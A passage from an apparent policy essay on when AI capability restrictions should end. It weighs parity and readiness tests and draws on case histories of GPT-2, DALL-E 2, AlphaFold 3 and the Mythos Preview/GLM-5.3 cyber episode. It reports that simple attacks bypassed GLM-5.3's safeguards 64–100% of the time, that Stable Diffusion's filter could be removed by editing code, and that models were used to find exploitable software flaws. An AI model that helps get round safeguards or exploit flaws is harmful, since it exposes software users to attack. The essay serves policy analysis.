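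A floor would stop this. If the policy required safeguards always to stop at least 70 per cent of attacks, OpenAI could relax them once and no further. But once an equivalent model without safeguards can be downloaded, skilled attackers will use that instead, and some of the requests OpenAI's safeguards still block will come from people like the investigators at Hugging Face. The floor is easiest to justify where the downloadable model has not caught up, as may be true in chemistry or biology, and against opportunists who won't take the trouble to run a model themselves.

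### Parity before the defences are ready

When GLM-5.3 was released, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unfixed. An obvious response is to require a readiness test as well as a parity test, so that the restriction ends only when others have the capability and defenders have fixed the flaws. The 1996 GPS policy worked a little like this, since it gave the armed forces time to prepare.

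But a readiness test could do harm if it applied to the whole restriction. If attackers already have an equivalent model, late repairs make a hospital's security contractor need the restricted one more urgently, so poor readiness is a reason to admit more defenders immediately. It can justify delaying only public access, which would include people who can't run GLM-5.3 but could open an account with Anthropic. The sample clause therefore allows a delay in its sixth step but not in its fifth.

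The delay also needs a limit. Repairs to open-source software have fallen so far behind reports of flaws that an AI developer could claim for years that defenders were not ready. Clinton's policy gave the armed forces at most a decade. The satellite rule normally gives the government three years to find other protections. Both periods are much too long for a capability that spreads in months, but the people who had to prepare knew their deadline.

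### Who measures parity

Companies can exaggerate how well their AI models perform, and this is hard to detect. Sellers of satellite images could not exaggerate much. When NOAA had its sample images measured, their resolution differed from the advertised figure by less than 6 centimetres on average. Z.ai and Anthropic reported very different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3, which shows how much more an AI result depends on who runs the test.

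The developer of the restricted model is no more reliable as a judge, because it has its own stake in the result and can choose which tests to publish.

The certifier should therefore be a body that sells no models, runs both models itself and keeps its tasks secret until it has finished. CAISI and the UK's AISI have the necessary skills. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which suspended access to Mythos 5 in June, and it could be pressed to reach a finding that suited the government's policy on Chinese models. If the two institutes tested separately and published on the same day, a government would find it harder to shape the result. They would still need the restricted developer to give them access before the restriction begins, because otherwise neither could record what its model could do in April.

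## Looking back on capabilities that others soon matched

Once others match a restricted capability, people can see how the public uses it, and they start to argue about whether the restriction was needed. Whether the developer's decision was sensible given what it knew at the time is a separate question from how it turned out.

### When a sensible decision looks needless

Suppose a developer thinks that releasing a model immediately has a 10 per cent chance of causing 200 units of harm, and that a restriction would prevent this harm but cause a loss of 5 units. The expected harm from immediate release is 20 units, so the developer should restrict the model. Nine times out of ten, the release would have been harmless, so critics who say afterwards that the restriction prevented nothing will usually be right, but it doesn't follow that the developer should have released the model immediately.

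People who give warnings face the same problem. In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that those who forecast that AI might transform the world in 2027 should lose some credibility if it doesn't, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99 per cent sure of Clinton.

A small calculation supports him. If one forecaster gave a disaster a 10 per cent chance, another gave it 1 per cent, and no disaster happens, someone who had trusted them equally should now think there is about a 52 per cent chance that the second is the better forecaster. A forecaster who had said 90 per cent would lose far more credibility. Many warnings about AI come with no probability, so it is hard to say how wrong they were.

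The absence of a disaster is also stronger evidence of safety in some circumstances than in others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a capability is dangerous, meaning that an immediate release would probably cause a disaster. The table shows how much each of three observations, on its own, should change that estimate. The numbers are illustrative.

| What happened | Chance of this if the capability was dangerous | Chance if it was harmless | Revised chance that it was dangerous |
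|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster while the restriction lasted | 80% | 100% | 26% |
| No disaster after an open release, with defences unchanged | 20% | 100% | 8% |
| No disaster after an open release, with many flaws repaired first | 60% | 100% | 20% |

The absence of harm while a capability is restricted is little evidence of whether the restriction was needed, because there would be no harm if it worked or if it was needless. If a rival then releases the capability openly and still no harm follows, that is much stronger evidence that the restriction was needless, unless defenders used the time before the release to make the capability less dangerous.

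Judging whether a restriction succeeded or was unnecessary requires comparing what happened with what would have happened after an immediate release. Nobody can observe the latter, but researchers could compare software whose makers had early access with similar software whose makers did not. Suppose attackers exploited 10 flaws in each group in the three months before the open release, then 12 in the early-access group and 30 in the other in the three months after. If both groups would have had the same number without early access, it prevented the exploitation of 18 flaws.

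That assumption is doubtful, since developers choose partners with good security staff. But the comparison would also understate the benefit somewhat, because repairs to shared software protect both groups.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. Commey calls this staged release the "canonical example of using time as a policy instrument".

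On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version of OpenAI's full model. They trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that anyone with similar means could have done the same. Their release came 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before OpenAI published the original.

OpenAI used the interval for research, some of it with four outside institutions. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version that was already public, so the final release would add little. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

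GPT-2 fits the second row of the table well. Anyone could download the replica from August onward, and nobody had fixed the underlying weakness in the meantime, since readers' gullibility can't be patched like a software flaw. No wave of fake news followed, so an open release in February almost certainly would not have caused the feared harm either.

Critics said at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and enjoying the publicity, and many people now remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. Others value the restriction as practice for handling more dangerous models. Both views can be right. The restriction deprived the public of very little, and OpenAI had less evidence in February than in November. But the practice was useful only if developers learned from it, and the most obvious lesson was how cheaply outsiders could copy a model once they knew it was possible.

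### DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It admitted a small group of users and put other applicants on a waiting list while it studied the risks and improved its filters. It had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and it blocked requests for sexual or violent images. In July it began admitting a million people from the list.

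On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model that ran on a good gaming graphics card. The model came with a filter that users could disable by changing a few lines of code. OpenAI ended its waiting list on 28 September and credited better filters. Competition probably mattered too, since Midjourney, another image service, had opened to the public in July.

The open models caused serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence that people used such models to make sexual images of others without their consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. Offenders could make the images on their own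 computers, where no provider would see the requests.

OpenAI was therefore right that image generators were dangerous, and the lack of a major scandal around DALL-E 2 that summer was not evidence against this. But its waiting list delayed the danger by at most 138 days, and very few of the people who would have to deal with the harm used that time to prepare. The United States had no federal law against publishing such fakes until 2025.

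OpenAI's choice of training data for DALL-E 2 may have mattered more than the timing of public access. Because OpenAI had removed sexual images from that data, the model would have been worse at producing them even if someone had stolen its weights. Stability AI filtered its training data more strictly for a new version of Stable Diffusion in November 2022, but some users complained and kept using the older version, which they had already downloaded.

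### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The paper outlined the method but did not include working code. Scientists could make a limited number of predictions a day on a free website, but not for commercial work or for most potential drugs.

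The reasons for withholding the code were mixed. DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts about risks, including biological ones. But Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice-president, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, mainly because they could not check or build on a result without its code. *Nature*, which normally expects authors to share code, defended its exception partly by saying that companies often don't publish their research at all.

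Days later, DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3's code within six months. By September the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had published rival models. Chai reported a success rate of 77 per cent on a common test of how drugs bind to proteins, against 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind released its code on 11 November for non-commercial use, and offered the weights to academics who applied. Less than a week later, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, a model that companies could use as well.

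The terms suggest that commerce mattered more than safety. A ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic from competitors but would not deter someone making a weapon. DeepMind also never named a safety measure that it needed the six months to complete. Isomorphic may have gained a useful lead, while other scientists lost time and several laboratories rebuilt what DeepMind already had.

No public evidence connects the rival models to biological misuse. That is only mildly reassuring, because a weapons programme would try to stay secret, and a structure predictor would be one small part of it. Restricting a capability can also lead others to match it sooner. The replicas of GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 came partly from people who wanted what the developer was withholding, or wanted to show that withholding it was pointless.

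### What people said about Mythos in April

The warnings about Claude Mythos Preview, several of which Lambert later collected, were much graver. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Mowshowitz expected "chaos", with attackers knowing of flaws in nearly all the world's software that others did not know about. Anthropic, more guarded, wrote that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread to careless developers.

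In *Claude Mythos #2*, Mowshowitz called the restriction necessary and every alternative vastly worse. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, described the model in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* as by far the best automated system for finding flaws and writing exploits. Another guest, former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer, had told one of the developers of a supposedly secure program about its decades-old bug over the phone, and the developer said nothing.

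Others suspected hype. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Mythos was probably less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, and quoted a friend who complained that outsiders could not test it. The Indian Express column *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* cited a study in which a coordinated group of open models found ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome. The column added that most successful attacks use known flaws that owners haven't patched.

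Marcus nevertheless praised Anthropic's "admirable restraint", so a sceptic and a believer both approved of withholding the model. But Marcus objected that the public had to rely on individual chief executives' judgement, and he wanted government oversight. Even Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, conceded in April that an open model of this kind was a harder case than earlier scares, because the risk to computer systems was less hypothetical.

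This agreement is good evidence that the decision was reasonable. Anthropic could end the restriction at any time but could not have taken back published weights, and thousands of real flaws already supported its concern. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to advertise a frightening model. That is a reason to check its claims, which outsiders could not do in April, but it hardly justifies releasing the model so that they could.

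On 28 April, Chmura made a modest, testable forecast that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months. The October attacks on Plex, which used a flaw whose fix had come out two months earlier, are an example. A few examples can't show that such attacks became more common, let alone that Mythos-class models caused any increase.

### Would an open release have been fine?

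In early October Lambert argued that the April warnings had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. He thought such a leak would have clearly increased security incidents and been bad for society, but that it would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump in risk.

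Lambert was right to look at GLM-5.3's release, which was much closer to the event people feared than several quiet months under restriction were. He also pointed out that the strongest critics of open models had in effect made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

His inference from September to April is weaker. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Mozilla and other Glasswing partners had spent months fixing their software, which puts this case in the third row of the table above. GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview only on some exploit tests. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, use it and get caught.

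The PHP flaws disclosed in October show how hard the comparison is. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that people had noticed the main bug in 2024 but thought it unimportant. Dan Lorenc, whose company published its fix early, said his team rediscovered the bug in one night by asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". With such a model in April, an attacker might have found the bug before anyone was preparing a fix.

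But GLM-5.3 had been available for about seven weeks before the first known attempt to exploit the flaws, and nobody has linked that attempt to an open model. GLM-5.3 may not have been good enough to find the bug, or perhaps no criminal thought to use it to look. Somebody may also have found the bug and exploited it without being noticed.

On 30 October, after the Black October incidents, Lambert largely stood by his argument but no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he described as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He said he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He thought little separated a future in which technology companies have to work extra hard from one in which public infrastructure goes down. He wrote that the chaos had so far affected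 only companies that run large digital products.

He also thought that finding a flaw was only one step towards harm. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for instance, an attacker would still have had to put up a malicious website and get people to visit it. (Criminals do this routinely, so it is a real obstacle but not a high one.)

Even if true, Lambert's original claim would not show that the restriction was a mistake. A five-month restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes, even if it doesn't prevent a catastrophe, and Lambert accepted that an open release in April would have caused more attacks. His claim is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban on open models, which would harm the public far more than a few months' wait.

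### How others judged it by November

Mowshowitz compared the response to the PHP flaws with the work on the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers malfunction at the start of 2000. He thought things could have gone very badly if people had not done the work. The Internet Archive went offline when attacks began and used Claude to write fixes for its old versions of PHP. It tested the fixes with simulated attacks by models on its own machines and was back online within about a day.

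Y2K has a rough comparison group, which Mythos lacks. Some countries prepared much less than the United States and still had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the American effort was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that American companies had repaired. Comparing firms inside and outside Glasswing has the same problem, because a partner's work may have protected a firm without access from an attack.

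In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz agreed with Lambert that there had been no major damage so far, but thought the world was "on borrowed time". He attributed the lack of damage to security researchers, not criminals, having carried out most of the important hacks, including one that got into Anthropic's internal messages through another company's software.

The Bloomberg Opinion editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* was more optimistic. It argued that the surge in newly discovered flaws was a sign of progress and that defenders had at least a temporary advantage. Its strongest evidence was Google's finding that monthly disclosures had roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, while attackers exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws.

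That figure covers the months before GLM-5.3 existed, so it can't show what attackers do with an open model of its class. It is at least consistent with a restriction that worked. The number of exploited flaws can also rise while the percentage stays low. If disclosures double from 5,000 to 10,000 a month and attackers keep exploiting 0.2 per cent, the number of exploited flaws rises from 10 to 20.

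In Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, a security researcher at Vanderbilt University called the PHP repair "luck, not a system". The defenders had two months only because they found the flaws before anyone hostile did. He considers the lead of the closed American laboratories the most valuable defensive asset. In his view, that lead is useful because users of closed models find flaws first, which requires enough defenders to have access to those models.

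### Anthropic's claim of a head start

Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, argue that limited release gave trusted defenders a head start, and cite the more than 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing. That count doesn't measure whether anyone installed fixes. Bloomberg's editors credit Glasswing with 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but they give no source, and Fasano and colleagues were still using the lower figure at the end of September.

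Fasano and colleagues also argue that the months mattered because the model that came next, GLM-5.3, had safeguards that were easier to bypass. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic is comparing its own product with a competitor's, but the result agrees with what people already knew about refusals in downloadable models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

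The best evidence of a real benefit is still Firefox, where Mozilla found and repaired hundreds of flaws. But in November OpenAI announced that it had found 81 new vulnerabilities in the browser, according to Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* Although some may have been minor or in new code, if many were old, an attacker with a different model could still have found a way in after Mozilla's spring repairs.

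Fernholz also describes the harm of keeping restrictions after others have caught up. Max Justicz, a start-up founder who studies security as a hobby, used OpenAI's programme for vetted users to find, within two hours, a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu. He had joined by uploading a photograph of his driving licence. He says OpenAI has since made the models in his tier worse at such work. Other defenders complained that they were restricted while attackers use open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI said its vetted users numbered only in the thousands.

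These complaints concern OpenAI's rules in the autumn, not Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview. On the available evidence, that decision was reasonable and probably did some good, mostly for users of software whose makers had both early access and the staff to use it. There is no good evidence that it averted a disaster. The reasons for withholding the model in those first months also don't justify keeping the same capabilities from competent defenders after August, when attackers could download a model that performed about as well on some of the same tests.

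### What four cases can show

All four cases come from a narrow group of capabilities, those that others matched within about six months without a sudden catastrophe. Even a longer list of such cases would be weak evidence about rare dangers. If one restricted capability in twenty would cause a catastrophe on release, there would still be about an 81 per cent chance that four in a row would not.

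The most dangerous future capabilities may also differ in kind. Software makers could repair flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, often within days. If a model helped someone make a pandemic virus, the outbreak might be the first clear evidence that the restriction had been justified. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that US agencies and large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances. Replacing broken encryption protects a company's future messages, but not those an enemy has already recorded. Mowshowitz also warns that AI will gain abilities nobody thought to list.

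| Case | Reason for the restriction | First open match | What the case can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Replica by two graduates, after about 6 months | A feared harm may not come even when defences haven't changed | Whether much stronger text models are safe to release |
| DALL-E 2 | Harmful images and unfinished filters | Stable Diffusion, after 4½ months | Real harm can come through a rival's model | How much abuse an open DALL-E 2 would have caused |
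| AlphaFold 3 | Drug discovery business, with some concern about biology | Rival models, within about 4 months | Outsiders can quickly rebuild a method from a published outline | Whether the delay prevented any biological misuse |
| Mythos Preview | Flaws that attackers could exploit before anyone repaired them | GLM-5.3, on some exploit tests, in under 5 months | A head start can get some important software repaired | Whether an open release in April would have been a disaster |
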